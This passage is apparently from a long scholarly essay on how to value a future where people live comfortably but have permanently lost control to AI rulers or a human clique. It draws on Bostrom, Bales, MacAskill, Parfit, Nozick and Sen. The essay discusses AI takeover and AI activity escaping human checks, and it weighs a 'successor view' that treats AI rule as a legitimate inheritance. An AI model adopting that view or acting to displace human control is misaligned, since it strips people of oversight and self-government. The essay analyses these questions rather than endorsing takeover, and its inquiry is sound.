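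Rulers would have reasons to want such an arrangement even if they did not plan a permanent tyranny. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials that remain under control do not take bribes, build their own power bases or defy orders on grounds of conscience, so they would appeal to any government that values stability. Rulers may also be sincere in their aims. In one of the shrieks that Bostrom described in 2002, a small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence, and the world permanently comes to reflect that group's values. In one of his crunches, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent any uprising. He compares the result to Huxley's *Brave New World*.

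Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. Bostrom's main whimper is an evolutionary process in which competition favours whatever spreads fastest, whether or not anyone values it. Once started, this process may be impossible to stop, because those who carry on overtake anyone who drops out. The AI variant of the test case could become permanent in this way even if no AI system aimed to keep power.

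It is unclear how likely any of this is. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later work with Finnveden and Shulman is much more thorough, but it mainly concerns what would be technically feasible, rather than whether anyone would build such institutions or whether their rivals would let them.

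How much this uncertainty matters depends on the discount rate. At 2 percent a year, the first century accounts for 86 percent of the value of a constant stream of welfare, so a planner who discounts at that rate should be nearly as worried by a century without control as by a permanent loss. One who gives future centuries full weight should care almost entirely about permanence, and so needs to estimate the probability that people will recover control rather than assume they never will.

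### Whether losing control is itself a loss

Even a permanent loss of control might not be bad for anyone. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to secure a good life for oneself, including food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

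In the AI variant of the test case, people are disenfranchised but not obviously incapacitated. Whether they are also dominated depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who controls the players' training with their consent and for their good, which does not disempower them. AI rulers might benefit people without acting for their benefit, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be domination. In the second variant, where a clique rules, nearly every human is dominated, but humanity is not disenfranchised, because Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. An evaluator who measured only humanity's influence over civilisation would therefore miss this variant. When only values are fixed, none of the three terms clearly applies.

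Bales also disputes the assumption that powerful AI must leave people powerless, since some can become more able to get things done without others becoming less able. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. AI systems might prefer trade to force, because force invites retaliation, and systems with limited goals would have little reason to direct civilisation. But Bales says little about whether disempowerment is undesirable, noting only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the end of democratic control.

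Some people go further and think that AI successors could make up for whatever humans lose. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this possibility in a welfare function:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt.

C is human consumption, r is the discount rate, and X is AI activity that escapes human checking and departs from human intentions. This activity uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested. The weight λ runs from 0, which Catalini and colleagues call the parasite view, to 1, the successor view. On the parasite view, the activity is pure waste. On the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and their consumption is a legitimate inheritance, so even the collapse of human consumption could be acceptable if the AI civilisation did well enough. Catalini and colleagues do not endorse the successor view. They want people to improve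 their own abilities enough to remain the AI systems' "cognitive peers".

Neither end of the scale gives human control any weight. On the parasite view, runaway AI is bad only because it takes resources from people. In the test case people still consume ten times as much as today, so the world scores the same as its twin under human control. On the successor view it can score higher than the twin, because the AI rulers' welfare is added to the total. The formula also represents the successor view oddly. X is zero for AI systems that do exactly what people intend, so a disobedient AI system adds to the total but a contented, obedient one does not.

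A serious argument supports the successor view. Bostrom points out that there is no reason to think the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth valuing. If AI systems have experiences that can go well or badly, excluding them needs a justification. If they have no such experiences, V should be zero however much they consume, and nothing compensates for the human loss. Even if they have them, their gains go to them and not to the humans who lost control. Happy AI systems could presumably also exist in a world where humans kept a say. The successor view gives a reason to count AI welfare but does not show that human disempowerment is harmless.

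On the other side, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to humanity as a vast shared project. On this view, the shape of history matters beyond the quality of life at any given time, much as the shape of a person's life matters beyond its pleasant moments. People who live comfortably while others decide everything have arguably dropped out of the project. But AI systems that cared about the same science, art and justice might be carrying it on, so Adams's view does not settle whether this loss of control is a catastrophe. Bostrom adds a more cautious argument, that someone who is unsure whether an outcome is bad but sure that it is not good has a reason to avoid it. This is enough to put the loss of democratic control on the list, at least for anyone who sees nothing good in it, but it does not establish how large the loss is.

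### Scoring disempowerment as extinction, or as nothing

One common shortcut is to put permanent disempowerment in the same category as extinction. MacAskill (2025) does this in *Better Futures* to make a different point. He treats the expected value of the future as the product of Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future with roughly no value, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that, as a share of the best feasible one. If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, the future is worth 8 percent of the best. Raising Surviving to 100 percent would increase this to 10 percent. Raising Flourishing to 100 percent would increase it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. If Surviving is 99 percent and Flourishing is 1 percent, the gain from raising Flourishing to 100 percent is 9,801 times as large as the gain from doing the same for Surviving.

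MacAskill's argument is a good reason to look beyond survival, but he classifies variants of the test case differently even when they feel the same to the people living in them. He counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, yet lists reducing the concentration of power among humans as work on Flourishing. Comfortable people under AI rulers would therefore score about zero, while equally comfortable people ruled by a small group of humans would count as having survived into a poor future. The second essay, written with Fin Moorhouse, also allows that AI systems with the right moral views could run a near-best society, which is hard to reconcile with scoring life under AI rulers at about zero.

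Rounding the value of a few billion comfortable lives to zero is defensible on MacAskill's scale. If the best futures are enormously better than a common-sense utopia, those lives are worth close to zero by comparison, whoever is in charge. An economist who measures welfare against today's living standards cannot round them to zero, because by that measure they are better than ours.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let the control share, κ, be the fraction of a future's welfare that disappears if humans have no control in it. Suppose that a prosperous future under human control scores 100, extinction scores 0, and comfortable disempowerment scores 100(1 − κ). Policy A carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and a 10 percent risk of comfortable disempowerment. Policy B carries risks of 6 percent and 4 percent. Their expected scores are

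A = 99 − 10κ and B = 94 − 4κ.

A planner who treats disempowerment as equivalent to extinction has set κ to 1. That planner adds up the risks, gets 11 percent for A and 10 percent for B, and chooses B, even though B is six times as likely as A to kill everyone. B is better only if κ is above five sixths, meaning that people in the test case have lost more than 83 percent of what their lives would otherwise be worth. The planner would also see no point in making life under AI rulers more bearable, since that life scores zero either way. In a world like Orwell's, many people might be better off dead, so even zero may be too high a score.

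Leaving disempowerment out sets κ to 0, which can be just as large a mistake. Suppose policy C carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and a 90 percent risk of comfortable disempowerment, while policy D carries a 2 percent risk of extinction and no risk of disempowerment. C scores 99 − 90κ and D scores 98. With κ at 0, the planner chooses C and accepts a 90 percent risk of losing human control to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. D is better if control is worth even 1.2 percent of welfare.

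To avoid both errors, the evaluator needs to list extinction, comfortable disempowerment and miserable disempowerment separately and score each one. Rule by AI and rule by a clique also need separate entries if the evaluator thinks it matters who holds power. For every entry in which people survive, the evaluator should estimate the chance that they regain control.

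## Testing theories of well-being on a comfortable world without control

Whether people in the test case have lost anything depends on what makes a life go well for them. Two evaluators could agree on every fact about that world, yet one could set the control share at zero and the other at one half because they hold different theories of well-being. Parfit (1984) divided these theories into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. On hedonistic theories, the best life is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

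### How each theory scores the test case

Parfit notes that the pleasures of quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy have no felt quality in common, so his version of hedonism ranks experiences by which one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and this version implies that thinking in torment was better for him. On any version of hedonism, only what people can notice from the inside counts. In the test case, losing control therefore harms people exactly as much as it upsets them. It harms citizens who resent their AI rulers, but not citizens whom a ruling clique has designed to approve of the clique. If the rulers hid a takeover behind sham elections, hedonism implies that the deception would make people better off, as long as it worked.

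On desire theories, facts that people never discover can affect their well-being. The simplest version counts every desire, which Parfit thinks implausible. If he meets an ill stranger and hopes she recovers, her recovery years later, unknown to him, does not improve his life. The version he calls the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if others deceive them, even if they never find out, so sham elections would harm every voter who wanted a real say.

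It is less clear whether a wish for humanity to direct its own future is a desire about one's own life. Parfit imagines an exile who can never hear from his children. On the Success Theory, the exile's life is no worse if an avalanche kills one of them, but it is worse if their lives go badly because he raised them badly, since he wanted to be a successful parent. By the same reasoning, a wish to have a say in the laws one lives under would count as a desire about one's own life. A wish that humans should still be in charge in the year 5000 would mostly not count, except perhaps for people who had spent their lives working towards it. The Success Theory therefore misses much of humanity's loss of influence over civilisation.

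A regime that shapes what people want causes a different problem. Parfit compares two lives by asking how strongly the person would prefer each life while living it. If you would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, staying at home gives you the better evening. But if citizens of a democracy are mildly glad to live in one, while a clique designs its citizens to adore the regime, the same method ranks life under the clique higher.

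Parfit's preferred refinement, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole, helps a little. He designed it for cases like a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy. Adding up satisfied desires would count the addiction as a benefit, although most people would not want such a life. The refinement would stop a regime from raising its score by creating endless small wants and meeting them, but the regime could still raise it by also shaping what people wanted from their lives as a whole.

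Under an objective list theory, the verdict depends on what the list contains. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include deception, manipulation, and the loss of liberty or dignity. Self-government is not among his examples, but a clique that designs its citizens to approve of it is plainly manipulating them. Honest AI rulers who left people free in their private lives might do none of the bad things he lists.

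Parfit ends with the composite view that a good life consists of having worthwhile things while strongly wanting them. On this view, giving political power to contented people who do not want it would do them little or no good.

| Theory | AI systems rule | A clique rules | Values never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A loss only if people feel it | None if citizens sincerely approve | None |
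| Success Theory | A loss for people who want a say | None if citizens want the regime more strongly than they would have wanted democracy | Probably none |
| Objective list | A loss if self-government is on the list, or if the rulers deceive people | A loss through manipulation, and a larger one if self-government is on the list | None, unless choosing children's values counts as manipulation |
| Composite view | A loss only of worthwhile things that people want | Little loss from lacking power that nobody wants | Probably none |

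### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank and believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay unplugged to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

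Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, states the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for that person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, so a hedonist has to reject a premise. Bramble thinks Nozick never argues for the first premise and relies on readers to find it obvious. He also points out that Nozick meant to challenge desire theories. In a later version (1989), Nozick wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it. If someone said they would happily plug in, most of us would think they were making a mistake.

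If the experience machine argument succeeds, something besides felt experience matters to well-being, but it doesn't follow that political control does. People in the test case have most of what the machine takes away, because they live in the real world, where they can raise children, write novels and climb mountains.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine, and they apply to the test case to different degrees. First, people want to do things, not just experience doing them. In the test case they can still do almost everything that one person or a small group can do, but they cannot change their constitution or vote out a government. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person. Someone living under AI rulers can be brave and kind, unlike someone in a tank, though with fewer chances to show political courage. Third, people want contact with a reality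 deeper than anything humans have made. People in the test case keep that contact unless their rulers lie about the world.

Nozick's "result machine", from the same passage, is closer to the test case. It brings about in the world whatever result you would have produced yourself. AI rulers who passed exactly the laws citizens would have chosen would be a political version of it. Nozick is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, and in 1989 he added that people want to choose freely and not just seem to. This is his best support for valuing control, but he declines to pursue the details, and his concern is with a person's own life. A voter in a country of 100 million people already lives under laws made almost entirely by others, so losing that vote is much less like having a machine live your life than losing the power to choose a career or a spouse would be.

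Nozick also took care to keep politics out of the example. In the 1989 version, friendly and trustworthy aliens provide the machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns against picturing the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, because viewers react to the loss of political freedom as well as to the illusion. The reaction to lost freedom is the one that matters for the test case, but experiments on Nozick's machine try to exclude it.

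### What people choose in experiments

If people refuse to enter an experience machine only because they prefer the life they already have, their refusal is weak evidence that they value reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a stranger at the door says your whole life has been a program in an experience machine and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard varied the life outside, with 24 students in each condition. When the alternative was a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 50 percent when it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

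De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether it is real or not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his finding that only 13 percent chose reality, but does not mention that their real life would have been in prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, since half the students turned down a luxurious real life, but it does not show that people place no value on reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that reversing the choice only shifts the bias toward the machine, which is now the familiar option.

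Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias from both sides. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. In Nozick's original, 66 of 79 students chose reality, but about a third of those 66 gave reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as a possible malfunction. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger called Boris, instead of oneself, added 12 points. Making Boris someone who had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12. In that final version, about 55 percent of students thought Boris should choose the machine, where his life would be far more enjoyable.

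An earlier run of the experiment, in 2011, is more relevant to control. Students in that run learned that Boris would still make autonomous decisions inside the machine, while students in the later run learned that he would only feel as if he did. Sixty percent of 124 students chose the machine when the autonomy was real, compared with the 55 percent who did when it was an illusion. The gap could easily be chance, and the two groups took the survey in different years. The samples are also too small to rule out an effect of 15 or 20 points. In addition, the autonomy described was Boris's power over his own life, not his say in how he is governed.

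Much of what looks like attachment to reality may be attachment to particular people. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), 140 Americans recruited online considered a machine that serves one person at a time, and 42 percent thought they should accept a place in it. Another 101 read that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, so they would lose contact with them whether or not they accepted, and 68 percent of this group would accept. People in the test case keep their family and friends, so they keep much of what made the participants want to stay in reality.

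Other changes to the wording matter too. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent when a pill replaced the machine. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, as the test case does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it therefore raises a different question, which is whether feelings should fit the circumstances. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis asked about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure. Only 5.3 percent of participants thought it a good future to aim for. That question is closer to an evaluator's task than a choice about one life is, but participants may have been judging whether such a future was morally right, or may simply have found it repulsive.

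In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte (2023) planned an experiment with real money in which 1,500 participants would each make choices for a man called Alex. Alex would receive two economics books with handwritten notes, either by the books' authors or fake, and nobody could tell the difference afterwards. He preferred the authentic notes. Participants would decide how much of a surprise bonus he should give up to get them, both when he would learn which he had received and when he would not. Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports that 42 percent of participants treated welfare as independent of a person's beliefs, 22 percent treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29 percent cared about both.

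If people reason about voting as they do about handwritten notes, most would think that sham elections harm a citizen who wants real ones. But every participant knew that Alex wanted the originals, so the result supports desire theories at least as much as objective list theories. It also isn't evidence about citizens who no longer want a say.

### The hedonist reply

A hedonist can accept that people dislike the experience machine but argue that this is poor evidence against hedonism. Status quo bias is one explanation for the dislike, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds risk aversion as another. Training in philosophy does not seem to make people's answers much more reliable. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers also answered inconsistently across versions of the scenario. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent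 of philosophers and 39 percent of other people had ignored part of the scenario or imagined something that was not in it.

Bramble answers that choices were only ever a way to prompt an intuition. Someone may refuse the machine out of fear and still correctly judge that a life inside it would not be best. But fear could distort that judgment too, and hedonists have proposed other ways it might go wrong. Matthew Silverstein argues that people come to want contact with reality because that desire usually makes them happier. Roger Crisp suggests an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive.

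The same explanation works at least as well for control. Throughout history, people without political power have been easy to rob, conscript and kill, so anyone would learn to fear powerlessness. The test case asks readers to imagine powerlessness without any of these consequences, forever. They may agree to the assumption and still react to what usually happens. (Whether the comfort would actually last is a separate question of fact.)

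Bramble asks hedonists which intuitions about well-being would survive if they dismissed every useful belief. Evolution and experience also shaped the belief that pleasure is good, so hedonists would have to dismiss that one too. This is a good answer to the claim that valuing control must be an error, but it does not show how much people would still dislike powerlessness if they really believed that nothing bad would follow.

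Some hedonists instead revise the theory. Fred Feldman proposes that pleasure adds more to well-being when it is taken in something true. On his view, someone who enjoys voting in a sham election, believing it is real, gains less well-being than someone who enjoys voting in a real one. But someone who knows that AI systems rule and enjoys a walk on the beach anyway loses nothing, because the revised theory still puts no value on control.

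Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a different difficulty, that people may confuse what is good for someone with what is morally good. Rule by a clique strikes most people as unjust, and they may express this by saying that the citizens are worse off. On welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters in judging a state of the world, an injustice that makes nobody's life worse should not lower the score. An evaluator who thinks it should has to deduct for the injustice separately.

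### Whether self-government belongs on the list

Someone who rejects hedonism still needs a reason to put control on an objective list. Philosophers usually defend an item by comparing two lives that differ only in whether they include it. Shelly Kagan, for example, imagines a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version this is true, and in the other they are deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think the deceived man had a worse life, which suggests that love and respect matter beyond the pleasure they bring.

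A comparable test for self-government might involve a foreigner who has lived for decades in a well-run country where she cannot vote. The law protects her, she speaks freely, and she has never taken much interest in politics. Suppose that giving her the vote would change no law and that she would never use it. It is hard to say that having the vote would make her life go much better. It is much easier to say that her life would go worse if someone stopped her from choosing her own job or friends. This suggests that the case for including personal autonomy on the list is stronger than the case for self-government. People in the comfortable world lose self-government but may keep personal autonomy.

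A defender of self-government could reply that the foreigner lives among citizens who can remove the government, and that she could perhaps become one of them. In the test case, no human can remove the government. People there may lose their standing as equals whom nobody can rule without answering to them, and Parfit's mention of dignity is compatible with this. On this view, a person can lose something important even if their vote never decided an election.

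The size of the loss depends on whether the item on the list is influence or standing. If it is influence, and citizens share it equally, each of 100 million voters holds one hundred-millionth of it. Doubling the population doubles the total value of people's comfort but leaves total influence unchanged, so the control share shrinks as the population grows. If the item is standing, each person loses the same amount whatever the population, and the control share does not shrink. Under a clique, a few people keep all the influence, but everyone else loses their standing. Where values never change but elections continue, people keep both influence and standing.

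An evaluator would need weights to turn even a complete list into a single number, and Parfit does not provide them. He does not say, for example, how much knowledge would make up for a loss of liberty. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach judges a society by what its people are able to do and be. It includes freedom without first settling such a list, but it also needs weights.

### Mistaking a strong intuition for a large weight

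Rowland's experiment shows how easily someone could overestimate that weight. He changed Weijers's scenario so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But he asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, which weakens the criticism. The same entry raises a better objection, which it calls the freebie problem. Nobody can be completely certain that hedonism is true, so anyone offered reality without losing any happiness should take it. We would therefore expect near-unanimity even if everyone thought reality was worth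 almost nothing.

It would be easy to make the same mistake with the test case, by treating how sure people are that one world is better as a measure of how much better they think it is. Asked to choose between the test case and an otherwise identical world under human control, almost everyone would presumably choose human control, and many would feel strongly about it. Their answer would show that they put the control share, κ, above zero, but not whether they put it at 1 percent or 80 percent, because they didn't have to give anything up.

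Rowland describes a position that distinguishes these, which he calls Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism. On this view, things other than pleasure are good for people in themselves, but pleasure counts for more than any of them. This would explain why more people chose reality in De Brigard's experiment when their real life was in Monaco instead of in prison. Nozick similarly thinks most people would accept somewhat less total happiness for a life that gets better over time, but might choose differently if the declining life contained vastly more happiness. He also asks how anyone could estimate what percentage of a good life happiness accounts for.

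If someone would give up consumption to keep human control, an evaluator can infer a lower bound on κ. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year scores 6 today and 6.9 in the test case. Someone who would rather stay in today's world, with human control and a tenth of the consumption, must think that 6.9(1 − κ) is less than 6, which puts κ above 13 percent. The same choice implies a κ above 28 percent with log utility and above about 8 percent with γ = 3. The bound depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, not on how strongly the person feels.

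Offering more money cannot raise the bound on κ much. At γ = 2 even unlimited consumption scores only 7, so anyone with κ above one seventh would refuse any amount, and a refusal would not distinguish a κ of 15 percent from one of 90 percent. Offering longer life is a better test. If mortality also halved, the test case would score 460 against 300 for the present, so anyone who still refused would have to put κ above 35 percent.

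## Scoring freedom and agency with Sen's capability approach

Amartya Sen thinks happiness and desire are too narrow a basis for judging a society. On his capability approach, the test case can score lower than its twin under human control even if people feel the same in both worlds.

### Sen's case against welfarism

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) argues against welfarism, the view that we should judge outcomes only by people's utility, whether utility means pleasure or fulfilled desire. Utilitarians, including Jones's social planner, are welfarists who add up everyone's utility. Other welfarists give priority to the worst-off person, but still judge that person's situation only by utility.

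Sen objects that welfarism ignores where pleasure comes from. Some people enjoy having others beneath them. The philosopher John Rawls thought this pleasure wrong in itself, but Sen points out that a much weaker judgment is enough to reject welfarism. Anyone who gives this pleasure even slightly less weight than equally intense pleasure from food or work is already using information besides utility. When a clique rules citizens who do not mind, a welfarist has to add the rulers' enjoyment of their power to total welfare and has no loss to subtract.

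Sen's other argument concerns a disabled man who gets less utility from each dollar than other people do. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum would give him less money, because others would get more utility from it, while someone who wanted everyone to have equal utility would give him more. But suppose the man is naturally cheerful, or expects so little that "his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow." He is then as happy as anyone, so the person who wants equal utility has no reason to help him either. Sen thinks that however happy the man is, he still has a claim to help because he cannot move about.

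Sen still treats happiness as relevant. A measure that counts both happiness and whether people are "hungry, cold, or oppressed" is no longer welfarist. An economist could therefore keep Jones's consumption term and add one for political power.

### Functionings, capabilities and agency

Sen calls the things a person does or is "functionings", such as being well fed or taking part in community life. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, and a person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings, or possible lives, they could choose.

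The standard illustration of the difference between functioning and capability, which Sen uses in *Development as Freedom* (1999), compares fasting with starving. A rich person who fasts may be as undernourished as a destitute person who starves, so they have the same functioning, but the rich person could eat. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* makes the same point about poets in garrets, who exercise their freedom if they choose to starve and lack it if society forces them to.

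The contrast between fasting and starving matters when people agree to give up control. Suppose one generation votes by a large majority to put AI systems permanently in charge. Those voters resemble people who fast, except that they can't later stop. Their grandchildren resemble people who starve, because they live under the same government without ever having had the choice.

In his Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (1984), Sen argues that we have to consider both people's well-being and their agency, and that neither includes the other. Well-being freedom is the freedom to achieve a good life for oneself. Agency freedom is the freedom to bring about whatever one values, even if it does nothing for one's own well-being. For example, a retired teacher might spend her evenings at dull meetings, campaigning to change how prisons treat inmates. If AI rulers banned the campaign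 and sent her on a cruise, she might enjoy her life more, but she would have lost agency freedom.

In the test case, agency freedom shrinks in some respects but not in others. With ten times her present income, the teacher could pay for prisoners' education or support their families. But she could not change a law that the rulers wanted to keep, even if every other citizen agreed with her.

In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) separates three questions: how much freedom a person has, how much it matters to that person's well-being, and how much it matters in judging the society. An evaluator could decide that losing the vote hardly affects a contented person's well-being and still rate the society lower for it. The control share, κ, would then include more than a loss of well-being.

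### People who grow content without power

Sen's cheerful man is close to a case of adaptive preferences, wants that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get. In later work, including *Development as Freedom*, Sen applies the idea to people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time. Their satisfaction depends partly on what they expect, and people who cannot escape a deprivation often lower their expectations to make life bearable. A satisfaction survey would then record an improvement even though their situation had not improved.

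Suppose that 60 percent of people resent AI rule in its first year and 5 percent resent it fifty years later. If we measure the loss by resentment, it has shrunk by more than nine tenths. But the loss in capabilities has not changed, because people are no more able to remove their rulers than in the first year.

The argument shows that contentment is weak evidence that people have lost nothing, but it doesn't follow that they have lost something, because people also stop wanting things that were never worth much. For example, hardly anyone today misses the right to settle an insult with a duel, and few would call this an adaptation to oppression. To tell adaptation from a sensible change of mind, an evaluator needs an independent reason to think political power is worth having.

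### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum bases her capability approach on human dignity. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that she wants to protect areas of freedom so central that a life without them is "not worthy of human dignity". She lists ten central capabilities and thinks everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each. The tenth is control over one's environment. Its political half is the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, and its material half includes holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

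The table applies her list to the three variants of the test case.

| Capability | AI systems rule | A clique rules | Values never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, bodily health | At least as good as today | At least as good as today | At least as good as today |
| Play; contact with other species; senses, imagination and thought | Grow with wealth, if the rulers allow free expression | Play grows; thought may shrink | Grow with wealth, though fewer new ideas about how to live |
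| Bodily integrity, emotions | Depend on how the rulers treat people | Depend on how the rulers treat people | Little change |
| Practical reason (forming and revising one's own idea of a good life) | Little change if the rulers leave people's minds alone | Falls if the rulers design what citizens want | Doubtful if parents choose their children's values |
| Affiliation, including standing as an equal | Humans remain one another's equals | Falls for everyone outside the clique | Little change |
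| Political control | Zero over the system of government | Zero for everyone outside the clique | Kept, though nobody uses it to change basic values |
| Material control | More property, but work may disappear | More property, held at the clique's pleasure | Grows with wealth |

Wealth improves several of these capabilities, and only half of one item must fall to zero under AI rule. For Nussbaum that is enough to make the society unacceptable, because more of one capability does not compensate for falling below the minimum in another. Many current governments also fail this standard. People could dispute whether a society falls below the minimum if its AI rulers let towns run their own schools and parks, since residents would still have some say in choices that govern their lives.

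### Counting the options

To score freedom itself, economists compare menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will get exactly one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Anonymity: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
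- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, does not change how they rank.

They proved that the only ranking of menus that satisfies all three conditions is by number of options. Suppose menu A offers a cruise, a safari or a ski trip, and menu B offers the power to keep the government or replace it. This ranking places A above B because A has three options and B has two.

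1. By anonymity, {cruise} and {keep} are equal. Adding the safari to both makes {cruise, safari} equal to {keep, safari}.
2. By anonymity, {safari} and {replace} are also equal. Adding "keep" to both makes {keep, safari} equal to {keep, replace}, which is menu B.
3. Menu B is therefore equal to {cruise, safari}.
4. By strict monotonicity, {safari, ski trip} beats {safari}. Adding the cruise to both means that menu A beats {cruise, safari}, and so it beats menu B.

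Three holidays therefore offer more freedom than the power to change a government.

Treating each option as a whole life, which combines a private life with a government, helps only a little. Suppose that people today can choose among 10 private lives and 4 governments, which makes 40 combinations. In the test case, they can choose among 1,000 private lives but have only one government, which makes 1,000 combinations. A twin world with the same wealth and a choice of 4 governments has 4,000. Counting combinations shows the loss when an evaluator compares the test case with its twin, but the test case still has 25 times as many combinations as the present.

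Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to anonymity. If the axioms don't require a second option to add freedom, they allow only one other ranking, in which all menus are equal. If removing an option that two menus share may also change their ranking, the axioms allow counting options up to a maximum, beyond which more options add nothing. A maximum would stop new holidays from raising the score indefinitely, but a holiday and a change of government would still count equally.

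Counting also goes wrong when options are nearly identical. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, give the example of a traveller choosing between a blue car and a red car. This traveller seems to have less freedom than one choosing between a red car and a train, yet both have two options. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. On that method, an election among ten parties that would all obey the same AI system offers one option, which seems right. But the method requires a yes-or-no judgment on whether any two options are similar. Bervoets and Gravel allow degrees of similarity and rank a set of options by its two most dissimilar members. Oddly, this makes a choice between walking and taking the train as diverse as a choice among walking, cycling, driving and taking the train.

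### Bringing in quality

Scoring a menu by its best option, as standard consumer theory does, accounts for quality but misses the loss of other options. Sen points out that the score stays the same even if every option except the one a person would have chosen disappears. It would also stay the same if AI rulers always passed the laws that voters would have passed.

Foster describes ways to combine the quality of options with their number. One is to rank menus by their best option and break ties by the number of options. If people would not use the power to remove their rulers, the test case and its twin have the same best option, and the twin ranks higher because it has more options. But any improvement in the best option, however small, would then outweigh a complete loss of control. Ranking by number first and breaking ties by quality has the opposite problem, because one extra option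 of any kind would outweigh any amount of comfort. A third method ranks one menu above another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one. This method still ranks the twin above the test case, but it leaves many other pairs of worlds unranked.

Another approach is to judge menus by a list of preferences that a person might have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good according to every preference on the list. This deals well with citizens whom a clique has designed to approve of the clique. The power to remove the clique counts as long as some preference on the list favors using it, even if no living citizen has that preference. But someone still has to choose the list. If it contains only one preference, the method reduces to comparing best options. One menu offers more freedom than another under a list of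 every conceivable preference only if it contains all the other's options and more, so today's world and the test case could not be ranked if each had an option that the other lacked.

All these methods score the options people have and ignore how people come to choose among them. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Perhaps society had barred women from engineering, a village chief had pressured her to want to teach, or an official had chosen for her. Each possibility has a counterpart in the test case, where AI rulers choose for people and a clique may both remove options and shape what people want. If parents fix their children's values, the children still have all their options, so only a measure that includes how people come to choose would record a loss.

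*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about which methods ordinary people use. In the study, 4,902 people in ten countries compared 15 pairs of hospital menus on behalf of two identical people. For each pair, participants said which menu gave more freedom, which had the best hospital and which was better overall. A large majority ranked freedom as if they were counting hospitals, but most gave more weight to quality when they judged the menus overall.

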